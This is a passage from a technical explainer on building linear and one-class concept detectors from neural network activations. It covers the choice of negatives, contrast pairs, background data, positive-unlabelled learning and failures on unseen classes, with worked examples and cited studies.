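LDA also has to estimate Σ, which is very hard in high dimensions. Schmalwasser and colleagues compared methods trained on 60 concept pictures and 60 random ones, using ResNet50 activations with about 340,000 dimensions on average. LDA was 72% accurate, difference-in-means 89%, logistic regression 92% and ridge regression 93%. On one vision transformer, however, LDA was more accurate than difference-in-means, at 89% versus 83%.

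Ridge regression fits the labels by least squares with a penalty λ on large weights. Schnoor and colleagues show that it approximates difference-in-means when the penalty is heavy. In the brightness example, the penalty in effect adds λ to each variance, which gives the direction (5 + λ, −4). This is the LDA direction when λ = 0 and nearly (1, 0) when λ = 100. A heavier penalty therefore makes the detector rely less on its estimate of the shared noise.

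### "This rather than that"

All of these directions depend on the negatives as much as on the positives. Suppose the positives are pictures of dogs on grass, with mean (2, 2). The first coordinate measures "dog" and the second measures "grass". The table shows the difference-in-means direction for three sets of negatives.

| Negatives | Mean of negatives | Direction | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|---|
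| Empty lawns | (0, 2) | (2, 0) | dog |
| Dogs on sofas | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | grass |
| Indoor pictures without dogs | (0, 0) | (2, 2) | dog, grass or both |

All three rows use the same positives. A contrastive detector measures what distinguishes the positives from the negatives, but its label describes only the positives. With the indoor negatives, the threshold is 4, an average dog on grass scores 8, and an average empty lawn scores exactly 4, so the detector would classify about half of all empty lawns as dogs.

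*Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) found this effect in trained networks. In a synthetic dataset where each object has exactly one colour, the concept activation vector (CAV) for "red" pointed partly away from those for "blue" and "green", so it represented "not blue" and "not green" as well as "red".

They also trained CAVs for features that doctors look for in skin lesions, such as regular or irregular blood vessels. With random lesion pictures as negatives, the CAVs were only 50–65% accurate. Accuracy rose to 60–75% with pictures that doctors had labelled as lacking the feature altogether, but the CAVs for opposite features then often became the most similar to each other. For example, the CAV for regular vessels had a positive similarity only with the one for irregular vessels.

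Nicolson and colleagues suspect that this happened because the two CAVs shared their negatives. "Regular rather than absent" and "irregular rather than absent" both imply that vessels are visible, and this shared component can outweigh the difference between them. They concluded that neither set of CAVs could be trusted to represent the medical features, even though the second set was more accurate.

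### Choosing the negatives

Random images or text are the easiest negatives to collect and the usual choice for CAVs, though they may include a few unlabelled positives. They represent a broad range of inputs, but the resulting direction also captures whatever tends to accompany the concept. For example, grass is common in pictures of dogs and horses but appears in few random pictures, so a detector for either animal gains accuracy by using grass as evidence.

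Using examples of other concepts as negatives narrows the contrast. Kim and colleagues, who introduced CAVs, also allowed this, for example with dotted and zigzag patterns as negatives for "striped". The resulting direction distinguishes stripes from other patterns, but it may not distinguish striped things from plain ones, because the positive and negative examples all have patterns.

Another option is to match the negatives to the positives in everything but the concept. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) recommends taking positives and negatives from the same output class of the network when looking for a misleading feature. For example, to find the direction for "ruler in the picture", one would compare malignant lesions photographed with and without a ruler. If all the rulers were in malignant pictures and the negatives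 were mostly benign, the direction would partly represent malignancy.

Hard negatives, such as wolves for "dog", help a detector distinguish a concept from similar ones, but how much they help depends on the method. Suppose the first coordinate measures "furry animal" and the second separates dogs from wolves. Dogs are at (4, 1), wolves at (4, −1) and teapots at (0, 0). If the negatives are 95 teapots and five wolves, their mean is (0.2, −0.05), so the difference-in-means direction is (3.8, 1.05). Wolves then score about 14 and dogs about 16, both above the threshold of about 8.5, so the detector classifies every wolf as a dog.

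An SVM with weak regularisation finds a multiple of (1, 4) from the same examples. In that direction, dogs score 8 and both wolves and teapots score 0. Five wolves are enough because the SVM's direction depends on the examples near the boundary, whereas an average gives each wolf only a hundredth of the weight. Real dogs and wolves overlap more than this, but the same reasoning explains why a few hard negatives can improve a classifier much more than a mean.

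### Contrast pairs

A contrast pair is the closest possible match between a positive and a negative example, because the two inputs are identical except for the concept. A pair might be the same photograph with and without a timestamp, or the same question with a true and a false answer. Subtracting one activation from the other removes what they share, including topic, style and background.

The average difference over n matched pairs is the difference-in-means direction, but it is less noisy than the same estimate from n unmatched positives and n unmatched negatives. If each coordinate has variance σ² and the two members of a pair have correlation ρ, each coordinate of the average difference has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ)/n. With ρ = 0.9, ten pairs give the same variance as 100 unmatched positives and 100 unmatched negatives.

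Pairs can even make labels unnecessary. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns, Ye and colleagues introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2023), looks for a direction that represents truth in a language model. It works as follows:

1. Write each question twice, once with each of two opposite answers, without saying which is right.
2. Collect the activations a⁺ for one answer and a⁻ for the other. Subtract the average of each group, so that the words "yes" and "no" themselves don't give the answer away, and rescale.
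3. Train a probe p to minimise [p(a⁺) − (1 − p(a⁻))]² + min(p(a⁺), p(a⁻))², averaged over the pairs.

The first term penalizes inconsistency, since the probabilities of two opposite answers should add up to 1. The second rules out the trivial solution of giving every answer a probability of ½.

Most of CCS's accuracy comes from the pairs rather than from this training objective, which is its most distinctive part. Burns and colleagues also used the first principal component of the differences a⁺ − a⁻ as a detector, and its mean accuracy was 69.2%, compared with 71.2% for CCS. A variant based on LDA reached 69.8%. The small gap may not come from the objective, because CCS could also learn its threshold while the other two methods used a fixed one.

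The first principal component works here even though the first component of a set of dog pictures need not have anything to do with dogs. In a set of pairs, most other sources of variation cancel. Truth doesn't cancel, and it changes sign depending on which of the two answers is right, so it produces a large variance. For a score x on the first answer and y on the second, both with mean zero, the variance of the difference is

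Var(x − y) = E[x²] + E[y²] − 2E[xy]

The variance is large when the scores are far from zero and have opposite signs, which is roughly what the CCS objective rewards. But any other property that separates the two answers in the same way would also produce a large variance, and without labels the method can't identify which property it has found.

### How much the direction varies

CAVs trained on the same positives but different random negatives point in different directions. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, measured how fast this variation shrinks as the number of negatives, N, grows. They kept the positives fixed, trained 50 CAVs at each value of N, from 10 to 300, and summed the variances of all the coordinates. The total fell roughly as 1/N in experiments on images, text, tables and combined image-and-text models, as their theory predicts.

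For difference-in-means the reason is simple. Schnoor and colleagues give the covariance of the direction as

Cov(w) = Σ⁺/n⁺ + Σ⁻/n⁻

where Σ⁺ and Σ⁻ are the covariances of the positives and negatives, and n⁺ and n⁻ are their numbers. More negatives shrink only the last term. If positives and negatives are equally spread out and there are 50 of each, raising the number of negatives to 500 cuts the total variance by 45%, and no number of negatives can cut it by more than half. Wenkmann and Garreau's measure leaves out the error from the positives because they never redraw them.

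The 1/N rule is also rougher for some methods than for others. Wenkmann and Garreau fitted curves of the form a/N + b, where b is the variance that remains however many negatives there are. In one layer of ResNet-50, their curves imply these reductions between N = 10 and N = 300:

| Method | Fitted variance | Reduction from N = 10 to N = 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | 7.24/N + 0.011 | 95% |
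| Logistic regression | 7.71/N + 0.100 | 86% |
| SVM | 3.01/N + 0.488 | 37% |

A pure 1/N decline would give 97%. Most of the SVM's variance seems to come from another source, perhaps the randomness of the fitting algorithm.

Schmalwasser and colleagues found a similar gap when they trained CAVs against 30 different random sets. On ResNet50, the average cosine similarity between two CAVs for the same concept was 0.82 with FastCAV and 0.40 with SVMs. A similarity of 0.40 means the directions were about 66 degrees apart, yet the SVMs averaged 87% accuracy, compared with 89% for FastCAV. When dimensions far outnumber examples, many different directions separate the classes almost equally well, and small changes in the data or the fitting can determine which one the classifier finds. With difference-in-means, the data determine a single direction, and only the mean of the negatives changes between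 runs because the positive examples stay the same.

Pahde and colleagues add that noise unrelated to the label does not affect the mean difference on average, and that computing it requires no tuning of regularisation strength. However, if the positive examples all show dogs on grass, adding more random pictures makes the estimated difference more precise without removing the grass's contribution to it.

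### Probes trained on false positives

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues set out to measure how much of a probe's accuracy comes from such accompanying features. They trained a logistic regression probe on a late layer of ResNet50 for each of 148 kinds of object, including horses, cars and buildings. They used 50 pictures with the object and 50 without to train each probe, and 100 of each to test it.

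They then ran the horse probe on more pictures without horses until it had wrongly flagged 50 of them. They used these 50 pictures as the positive examples for a second probe, which was trained without any pictures labelled as horses. Finally, they tested the second probe on pictures of horses.

Across the 148 concepts, the standard probes averaged 81% accuracy and the probes trained on false positives averaged 74%, compared with 50% for guessing. The two probes' directions for each concept had a mean cosine similarity of 0.62. For comparison, the directions for "sink" and "toilet", which tend to appear in the same rooms, had a similarity of 0.44.

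The authors conclude that much of the standard probes' accuracy comes from shortcuts, features that predict the concept without being part of it. Pictures generated to activate the horse probe contained grass and hay, and those for boats contained water. The building probes often relied on the upper corners of the picture, possibly to detect sky.

The 74% figure probably overstates the role of shortcuts. The first probe selected the false positives, so they all score highly on its direction, and a probe trained on them will partly copy that direction whatever it represents. Some false positives may also share real features of the concept, as a cow shares legs and a tail with a horse. The experiment still shows that a probe can reach 74% without any examples of its concept, so an accuracy of 81% is poor evidence that a probe has found the right direction.

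A second test gives more direct evidence of shortcuts. The authors replaced the background of each test picture with a random one that didn't contain the concept. The standard probes' accuracy fell to 55%, from 83% in a repeat of the original test. Pasted backgrounds look unnatural, which may account for part of the drop.

They tried several remedies:

- **Pooling** adds up each feature over all positions in the picture, so that the probe can't use a feature in one particular corner.
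- **Segmentation** trains the probe to mark where the object is, using outlines drawn by people.
- **Mixing** averages the standard direction and the segmentation direction.
- **Joint training** optimises both aims at once.

| Method | Original pictures | New backgrounds | Original pictures, pooled | New backgrounds, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 83% | 55% | 85% | 57% |
| Difference-in-means | 80% | 54% | 82% | 54% |
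| Segmentation | 63% | 59% | 73% | 61% |
| Mixing | 83% | 57% | 85% | 59% |
| Joint training | 82% | 54% | 82% | 55% |

Pooling and segmentation helped, but no method exceeded 61% with new backgrounds. Difference-in-means did worst on these, although its results varied least across random sets. It also barely improved with more training pictures, while logistic regression kept improving. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues attribute this to averaging, which gives a single counterexample very little influence. If 99 of 100 pictures show horses on grass, the one showing a horse on a beach barely changes the mean.

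They also tried correcting the standard direction by subtracting the part it shared with the false-positive direction. For "car", this made roads and vegetation much less prominent in the generated pictures, but they report no accuracy for the corrected probes. They also suggest training on hard negatives but did not test this. The false positives they had already collected would be natural candidates, with their labels corrected.

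## Background data as a substitute for negatives

A one-class detector needs no negative examples, but how well it works still depends on what the negatives are like. Three premises lead to this conclusion:

1. The best score for telling dogs from everything else is the likelihood ratio p(a | dog) / p(a | rest). It compares how common an activation a is among dogs with how common it is among all other inputs.
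2. Ranking activations by p(a | dog) alone gives the same order if p(a | rest) is the same everywhere. If it varies, the order can be different.
3. A one-class detector ranks activations by p(a | dog), or by a rough estimate of it.

A one-class detector can be as good as any detector if the other inputs are spread evenly across activation space. If they aren't, another detector may do better, but finding it requires some knowledge of those inputs.

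### The assumption of an even spread

The first premise is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result from 1933. Lin, Shao and colleagues (2023) use it in *Class Incremental Learning via Likelihood Ratio Based Task Prediction* to prove that a threshold on the likelihood ratio gives the lowest false positive rate for any given miss rate, and that the ratio also gives the highest AUROC. If false positives must be limited, a detector should accept the activations with the highest ratio first, because they add the most dogs per false positive.

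The density of a concept's examples can be misleading on its own. Suppose dogs are normally distributed along some coordinate with mean 0 and variance 1, and everything else is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 0.01. A one-class detector treats 0 as the most typical value for a dog. But the density at 0 is ten times as high for other inputs as for dogs, while the density at 1 is about 3 × 10²⁰ times as high for dogs.

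Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, made the link between one-class detection and classification exact. Let h(a) be the density of the positives relative to some reference distribution, so that h(a) = 3 means a is three times as common among positives as in the reference. Now train a classifier on positives and reference samples, with ρ reference samples for every positive. For an ideal classifier, the probability that a is a positive is

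h(a) / (h(a) + ρ)

This exceeds ½ exactly when h(a) > ρ. The best classifier with the reference samples as negatives would therefore accept the region where the density exceeds a threshold. Steinwart and colleagues point out that nearest-neighbour density estimates and Gaussian mixtures implicitly use a uniform reference. Ruff and colleagues' result about minimising volume is another form of the same fact.

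One-class detectors can still work when the spread is uneven. If dogs have variance 1 and everything else has variance 4 around the same mean, the ratio and the dogs' density both fall steadily with distance from the mean, so they rank inputs in the same order. And if hardly any other inputs lie near the dogs, the distribution of those other inputs elsewhere makes little difference.

A more serious objection is that nobody can estimate p(a | rest). Lin and colleagues accept this for open-ended detection, where "the rest" includes every class in the world, and use the ratio only among a known set of classes. On inputs from outside that set, the ratio can do worse than the density alone. In their example, an activation of 10 is ten standard deviations from the average dog, but its ratio is extremely high because the modelled density of "the rest" is even lower there. The ratio detector would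 report a dog, and the one-class detector would not. Treating other inputs as evenly spread is crude, but it offers some protection against kinds that nobody thought to sample.

A uniform reference is still an odd choice when you can run the network on ordinary inputs. It also depends on the coordinates, which is why the smallest region around the dog activations changes from layer to layer. A ratio of two densities doesn't depend on the coordinates, because an invertible change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor at each point.

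The practical alternative to labelled negatives is a background set, a general sample of activations that nobody has labelled for the concept. Outlier exposure makes a similar substitution in anomaly detection by training on miscellaneous data.

### Subtracting the average activation

The simplest way to use a background set is mean-centring, which subtracts the background's average activation from the positives' average. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, justify it by writing the activation of each positive as

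aᵢ = αᵢ f + b + vᵢ

Suppose the activation for positive example i is αᵢf + b + vᵢ, where f is the direction that represents the concept, αᵢ is the concept's strength in the example, b is an offset that all activations share, and vᵢ is everything else about the example. If the vᵢ average to zero, the mean of the positives is αf + b, where α is the average strength. The mean of general activations is roughly b, so subtracting it from the mean of the positives leaves roughly αf.

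Subtracting the background mean separates the dogs at (10, 1) from the cats at (10, −1), whose raw means point in almost the same direction. If the background mean is (10, 0), the dog direction becomes (0, 1). Dogs then score 1 and cats score −1, including the stronger cat at (11, −1), which outscored the average dog before the subtraction. However, if every dog appeared on grass, the grass would still contribute to the dog direction.

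Jorgensen and colleagues tested centring for steering, which means adding a direction to a model's activations to change what it writes. At layer 15 of GPT-J, directions meant to trigger simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital, gave 45.7% accuracy with centring and 29.2% without. Most of the gain came from two of the six tasks. Centring didn't help at every layer, and the size of the shared offset did not seem to predict where it would help.

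Another of their results is more relevant to detection. They averaged GPT-2 XL's activations separately for fantasy, science fiction and sports stories, then found the words that each average pointed towards most strongly. Without centring, all three genres had the same top five words, including "unthinkable" and "enormous". With centring, the top words included "enchanted" and "magical" for fantasy and "interstellar" for science fiction.

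Interpretability researchers now routinely subtract a background mean, but they choose different backgrounds. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) subtracts the average over 100 baseline words, and *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) uses 99 words. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) does the same for simple concepts but uses 20 contrasting sentences as negatives for abstract ones such as "betrayal". *From Concepts to Components* (2025) subtracts nothing when no negatives are available, which leaves the shared offset in place.

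Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, tested centred directions as detectors of mathematical concepts. The method followed *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), which used it for emotions. A language model wrote up to 90 short texts for each concept. The concept's direction was the average activation at the last token of its texts, minus the average over the texts for all the concepts. The AUROC was 0.72–0.79 across the layers that separated the concepts best. A detector built the same way from word statistics reached 0.98.

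These directions also failed to detect whether an object belongs to a category. The integers under addition form an abelian group, meaning the order in which two elements are combined doesn't matter, but the symmetries of a triangle do not. Yet texts about the triangle's symmetries scored higher on "abelian group" than texts about the integers. Over all the categories, the AUROC for membership was 0.44–0.67.

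Gangloff then built directions from questions of the form "Is x an abelian group?", subtracting the average for non-members from the average for members. These directions reached an AUROC of 0.82–0.89 on questions about objects left out of the training data. The model therefore represented the information, but the centred direction didn't capture it. Matched negatives may explain much of the improvement, but Gangloff also changed the texts and the token position, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

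### When the background contains the concept

A background set usually contains some positives, because nobody has removed them. Suppose their share is π and their average activation is the same as that of the collected positives, μ⁺. If μ⁻ is the average of the true negatives, the background mean is

μ_b = πμ⁺ + (1 − π)μ⁻

and centring gives

μ⁺ − μ_b = (1 − π)(μ⁺ − μ⁻)

Subtracting the background mean from the concept mean gives the difference-in-means vector, shortened by the fraction π of background examples that contain the concept. If 10% of the background pictures show dogs, the dog vector is 10% shorter but ranks pictures in the same order. FastCAV is the case π = ½.

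The likelihood ratio is just as robust. If R is the true ratio of dogs to non-dogs at some activation, the ratio of dogs to background is

R / (πR + 1 − π)

This ratio rises whenever R rises, so it ranks examples in the same order as R. But it cannot exceed 1/π, so with 10% contamination (π = 0.1), even an unmistakable example of a dog is at most ten times as common among dog examples as in the background.

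Contamination moves μ_b toward μ⁺, so a threshold halfway between them is too close to the positives and the detector misses more of them. The estimated direction also becomes noisier, because the difference between the means shrinks while the error in the positives' mean does not. When half the background examples are positives (π = ½), the detector needs about four times as many positives to estimate the direction as accurately as it would with uncontaminated negatives.

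Worse, contamination magnifies any bias in the positives. Suppose the collected dogs are all on grass, with mean μ_g, while the dogs in the background are typical, with mean μ_d. Then

μ_g − μ_b = (1 − π)(μ_d − μ⁻) + (μ_g − μ_d)

The first term is the dog direction and the second is the grass. Only the first shrinks as π grows. This matters little for a rare concept, but it could matter for a common one, such as "French text" in a French newspaper archive.

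### One background covariance for many concepts

A background set can also supply the covariance that LDA needs. Hariharan, Malik and Ramanan (2012), in *Discriminative Decorrelation for Clustering and Classification*, estimated a mean μ_b and covariance Σ_b once, from 10,000 unlabelled photographs. To add a new kind of object, they averaged its positives to get μ⁺ and computed

w = Σ_b⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ_b)

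The new detector needs no negatives of its own. It doesn't need enough positives to estimate a covariance either. Tens of thousands of labelled positives would be expensive to collect, but a language model produces one unlabelled activation for every token it reads. (Nearby tokens are not independent, so in practice one would want more.)

Positives in the background don't rotate this direction either, as long as positives and negatives have the same covariance Σ. With δ = μ⁺ − μ⁻, the background covariance is Σ + π(1 − π)δδᵀ, and a standard formula for its inverse gives

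Σ_b⁻¹δ = Σ⁻¹δ / (1 + π(1 − π) δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)

The denominator is a scalar, so it doesn't change the direction. In the earlier example where brightness affects two coordinates equally, 10% contamination raises the first variance from 5 to 5.36, but the direction is still a multiple of (5, −4).

The background covariance can also partly substitute for hard negatives. With the earlier 95 teapots at (0, 0), five wolves at (4, −1) and dogs at (4, 1), centring alone scores wolves almost as high as dogs, as difference-in-means did. LDA separates them better because it discounts the direction (4, −1), along which the wolves make the background vary. If each coordinate also has noise with variance 0.01, the LDA direction is roughly (1, 3.7), which gives dogs a score of 7.7 and wolves 0.3. With noise of variance 1, the benefit mostly disappears, and the scores are 4.6 and 3.4.

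Hariharan and colleagues tested the method on pedestrian detection, using hand-designed features that describe the edges in a picture. They measured average precision, which is high when the top-ranked detections are correct. An SVM trained with hard negatives scored 79.7%, the background method scored 75.1%, and centring without the covariance scored less than 10%. Neighbouring edges are strongly correlated, so leaving out the covariance may do less harm with other features.

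The approach also works on neural network activations. *De-Correlating CNN Features for Generative Classification*, by Desai, Eledath and colleagues, used a network trained on ImageNet to detect 397 kinds of scene from 50 positives each. The average AUROC was 0.957. Labelling each image by its highest-scoring detector gave the right scene 36.4% of the time, compared with 0.25% for guessing.

That background included the test pictures, but including them wasn't the reason for the good result, since using only training pictures gave 36.9% accuracy. Replacing the background with 14,000 pictures from another dataset, designed for 20 kinds of object, reduced accuracy to 30.7%. The background has to resemble the inputs the detector will run on.

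### Learning from positive and unlabelled examples

Positive-unlabelled learning trains an ordinary classifier to separate the labelled positives from the background, then corrects for the positives hidden in it. Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, showed that the correction can be a single division. Let y = 1 mean that an example contains the concept and s = 1 that it has a label. Only positives have labels, and c is the share of positives that do. If every positive has the same chance c of having a label, then

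p(s = 1 | a) = p(y = 1 | a) × c

and therefore

p(y = 1 | a) = p(s = 1 | a) / c

The classifier estimates p(s = 1 | a). If c = 0.4 and the classifier outputs 0.3 for some activation, the probability that the concept is present is 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75. For 100 training examples with this activation, an output of 0.3 means that 30 have labels. Those 30 are 40% of the positives, so there are 75 positives, 45 of them unlabelled.

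Dividing by c leaves the ranking unchanged. It does change the threshold, since a probability of ½ now corresponds to an output of 0.2.

The probability of 0.75 applies when the labelled and unlabelled examples together form one random sample of the inputs. This is rarely true for concept detectors, because researchers usually gather the positives separately and add them to a background that is already representative. New inputs then resemble the background alone. Of the 100 examples, 70 are unlabelled and 45 of those are positive, so the right probability is 45/70, or about 0.64.

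The value of c is also hard to find. Elkan and Noto estimate it as the classifier's average output on held-out labelled positives. This estimate is correct if negatives never have the same activations as labelled positives, and too low if they sometimes do. Suppose the true c is 0.4 but the average labelled positive has only an 80% probability of being positive given its activation. The estimate would be 0.32, and dividing an output of 0.3 by it would give 0.94 instead of 0.75. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, explain that c can't be determined from the data alone, because a lack of labels could mean either that positives are rare or that few of them have labels. Estimating c therefore requires a further assumption, such as that certain kinds of input are always positive.

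Elkan and Noto tested their method on a protein database with 2,453 labelled positives and 4,906 unlabelled records. A manual check had found that 348 of the unlabelled records were positive. Training with all the correct labels gave an AUROC of 0.991. Treating the unlabelled records as negatives and rescaling gave 0.990, and so did a second method that counted each unlabelled record as partly positive and partly negative. This was a fairly easy test, since only 7% of the unlabelled records were positive.

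The assumption that every positive is equally likely to have a label is called "selected completely at random". Bekker and Davis describe how it fails in practice. For example, people with severe symptoms are more likely to see a doctor, so diagnosed patients are not typical of everyone with the disease.

The same thing happens when someone collects dog pictures. Suppose three-quarters of dogs are on grass and have a 50% chance of being labeled, while the rest are on sofas and have a 10% chance. Overall, c is 0.4. An unmistakable dog on a sofa gets an output of 0.1, which the formula turns into a probability of 0.25. A blurry animal on grass with an even chance of being a dog gets 0.25, which becomes 0.63, so the method ranks it above the unmistakable dog.

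Under the weaker assumption that Bekker and Davis call "selected at random", the chance of a label may depend on the example's features. The correct divisor is then the chance of a label for that kind of example, which is rarely known. *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* describes this as a particularly challenging setting. However, Bekker and Davis show that if the chance of a label depends only on how clearly positive an example is, and rises with it, the ranking of examples is still correct even though the probabilities are wrong.

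Another family of methods in the survey first picks out "reliable negatives", the unlabelled examples least like any positive, and then trains on those. This removes most hidden positives, but it also tends to remove the hard negatives. For a dog detector, the remaining negatives would include many teapots but few wolves.

### Between the two kinds of detector

All these methods are contrastive in that they compare the positives with something else, but they are closer to one-class detectors in what they require of the user.

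| Method | Needed besides positives | Work for each new concept |
|---|---|---|
| One-class density | nothing | fit a region to the positives |
| Mean-centring | background mean | average the positives |
| LDA with a stored background | background mean and covariance | average the positives and multiply by a stored matrix |
| Positive-unlabelled classifier | background examples, and c for probabilities | train a classifier |
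| Contrastive probe | labelled negatives | collect negatives and train a classifier |

None of the background methods requires finding or labelling negatives for a particular concept. Mean-centring and stored-background LDA also take little compute, like a simple one-class detector, and adding a concept doesn't change the existing detectors because all concepts share one background.

The background can also supply an estimate of the false positive rate (FPR), which positives alone cannot. The share of the background that a detector flags is

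π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR

where TPR is the true positive rate. In the earlier stream of 100,000 pictures with 100 dogs, the detector flags 1.09% of all pictures, very close to its true false positive rate of 1%. With a common concept the difference matters. If 15% of the background is positive, even a perfect detector has an AUROC of only 0.925 against it, because the hidden positives score as high as the labelled ones. *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* shows how to correct such figures when π is known.

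The main drawback of these methods is that they lack a closed boundary. Mean-centring, LDA and linear positive-unlabelled classifiers accept every input on one side of a flat surface, however far it is from any positive. Rejecting distant inputs requires a separate limit on the distance from the positives.

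## False positives on classes absent from training

A linear "dog" detector trained against teapots and bridges will eventually receive an input from an unseen class, one that was in neither the positives nor the negatives, such as llamas. It will report a dog if llamas fall on the dog side of its boundary, and the training data did not determine which side they fall on.

### The open-space argument

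Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013), in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, argued that linear detectors are badly suited to this situation:

1. A linear detector accepts an unbounded half-space.
2. The training examples occupy a small part of that half-space. Fitting tests the boundary only against them, so the detector accepts the rest by extrapolation.
3. An unseen class can lie anywhere, including deep inside the accepted half. If it does, it gets a high score, and raising the threshold may remove the real positives first.

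They call the region far from the training examples "open space". A detector's open-space risk is the share of its accepted volume that lies there. To keep the volumes finite, draw a ball of radius r around the training data and a larger ball of radius R with the same centre. If the boundary passes through the centre, the risk in d dimensions is

1 − (r/R)^d

When R = 2r, that is 75% in two dimensions and 99.9% in ten. In any number of dimensions, it approaches 100% as R grows.

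The argument's weak point is its use of volume, which again assumes that other inputs are evenly spread. A detector can accept a vast region without making a mistake there if no inputs fall in it. The argument establishes that training does nothing to prevent false positives on unseen classes, but experiments are needed to measure how many occur in practice.

### A worked comparison

Suppose activations have two coordinates, x and y. Each class is normally distributed around its own mean, with variance 1 in each coordinate and no correlation. The positives are dogs, with mean (3, 0), and the negatives are teapots, with mean (−3, 0).

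The best linear detector accepts every point with x > 0. The one-class detector accepts every point within 2.45 units of (3, 0), a circle that contains 95% of dogs. Two other classes, llamas at (3, 4) and wolves at (3, 1), were absent from training.

| Class | Mean | Linear detector accepts | One-class detector accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs (positives) | (3, 0) | 99.9% | 95% |
| Teapots (negatives) | (−3, 0) | 0.1% | 0.01% |
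| Llamas (unseen) | (3, 4) | 99.9% | 4% |
| Wolves (unseen) | (3, 1) | 99.9% | 87% |

The linear detector accepts a llama whenever x is positive. For llamas x has mean 3 and variance 1, so this happens with probability Φ(3) = 99.9%, where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. The score does not use y, the only coordinate that separates llamas from dogs. No threshold on x can tell them apart, because dogs and llamas have the same distribution of scores, which gives an AUROC of 0.5.

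For the one-class detector, the squared distance from a llama to the dogs' mean follows a noncentral chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom and noncentrality 4² = 16, and falls below 2.45² in 4% of cases.

The one-class detector does much worse on wolves, which overlap heavily with dogs. One remedy is to collect examples of wolves and train a linear detector to separate them from dogs. The new boundary lies halfway between the two means, at y = 0.5, so the detector accepts Φ(−0.5) = 31% of wolves and misses 31% of dogs. To miss only 5% of dogs, as the one-class detector does, it has to accept 74% of wolves. Training on wolves therefore reduces the share of wolves accepted only from 87% to 74%, because the two classes are hard to separate by any method.

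When retrained with new negatives in place of the old ones, the detector accepts 69% of teapots, because y carries no information about them. Keeping both conditions, x > 0 and y < 0.5, avoids this.

### Dilution by irrelevant dimensions

The one-class detector loses much of its advantage on real activations, which have thousands of dimensions. Suppose the activations in the example have 1,000 dimensions instead of two, and the 998 extra ones are noise with variance 1 for every class. The linear detector can ignore the noise, so its acceptance rates stay the same. The one-class detector weights every dimension equally, so it needs a much larger radius to include 95% of dogs.

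| Dimensions | Radius | Llamas accepted | Teapots accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.45 | 4% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 4.28 | 21% | under 1% |
| 100 | 11.2 | 71% | 27% |
| 1,000 | 32.8 | 90% | 80% |

In 1,000 dimensions, the average squared distance from the dogs' mean is 1,000 for dogs and 1,016 for llamas. Noise makes this squared distance vary by about 45 from one animal to the next, much more than the difference of 16 between the averages. Even teapots, which the linear detector almost never accepts, now pass four times out of five.

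Mahalanobis distance doesn't solve the problem, because the noise already has the same variance as the useful coordinates. Dropping the useless coordinates would solve it, but we would have to know which they are. If we keep only the coordinates that separate dogs from teapots, we are left with x, and a one-class detector on x alone accepts values within 1.96 of 3, which include 95% of llamas. Among dogs and teapots, y looks exactly like the noise, so we can only discover that it matters by including llamas or a background set varied enough to contain something like them.

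The example is unfavorable to the one-class detector in one respect, since a new class may well differ from the positives in many coordinates. If llamas differed from dogs by 4 units in ten of the 1,000 coordinates, the detector would accept only about 5% of the llamas.

### Confidence far from the data

Logistic regression can be more confident about unfamiliar inputs than about typical training examples. In the example, the ideal probability of "dog" is 1 / (1 + e^(−6x)), so the log-odds are 18 for the average dog and 180 for an input at (30, 40), which is far from every training example.

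Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that networks using ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, can be highly confident about inputs far from their training data. Such a network divides its input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function in each. If we keep scaling up an input, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there, the gaps between the class scores grow in proportion to the scaling, and the network's confidence in one class approaches 100%. This holds for almost every direction, on the mild condition that no two classes have identical weights within a region. Rejecting low-confidence inputs therefore can't catch these cases.

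Radial basis function networks don't become highly confident far from their training data. They add up terms of the form αe^(−γ‖x − xₗ‖²), where xₗ is a training example, and every term shrinks toward zero as the input x moves away from xₗ. Hein and colleagues showed that the confidence in each of K classes then approaches 1/K. With two classes that is ½, which indicates uncertainty but not that the concept is absent.

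The theorem concerns inputs that can grow without limit, but pixel values are bounded. Many unseen classes are also close to the training classes. The llamas in the example are only four units from the dogs, and the linear detector assigns them as much confidence as it assigns dogs.

### Does a better classifier solve the problem?

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, found that an image classifier's ability to reject unseen classes correlates strongly with its accuracy on the classes it was trained on. The correlation held across training objectives and architectures, on standard benchmarks and on ImageNet. They then improved only the classifier's ordinary accuracy, and a simple baseline that rejects an input when its highest class score is low matched or beat specialised methods on several benchmarks.

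This is good evidence that poor features often cause false positives on unseen classes. A network trained to distinguish hundreds of animals needs a feature like the y coordinate, and may then separate llamas from dogs without having been trained on llamas.

It is much weaker evidence about probes, because a probe can't improve the frozen network's features and learns only one distinction. The linear detector in the example has 99.9% accuracy on the classes it was trained on and still accepts 99.9% of llamas, so there is almost no room to reduce these false positives by improving closed-set accuracy.

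### Language-model probes on held-out datasets

Testing probes on entire datasets left out of training shows how they behave on unfamiliar text. Usually, training and test examples come from the same datasets, so the test contains no new kinds of input.

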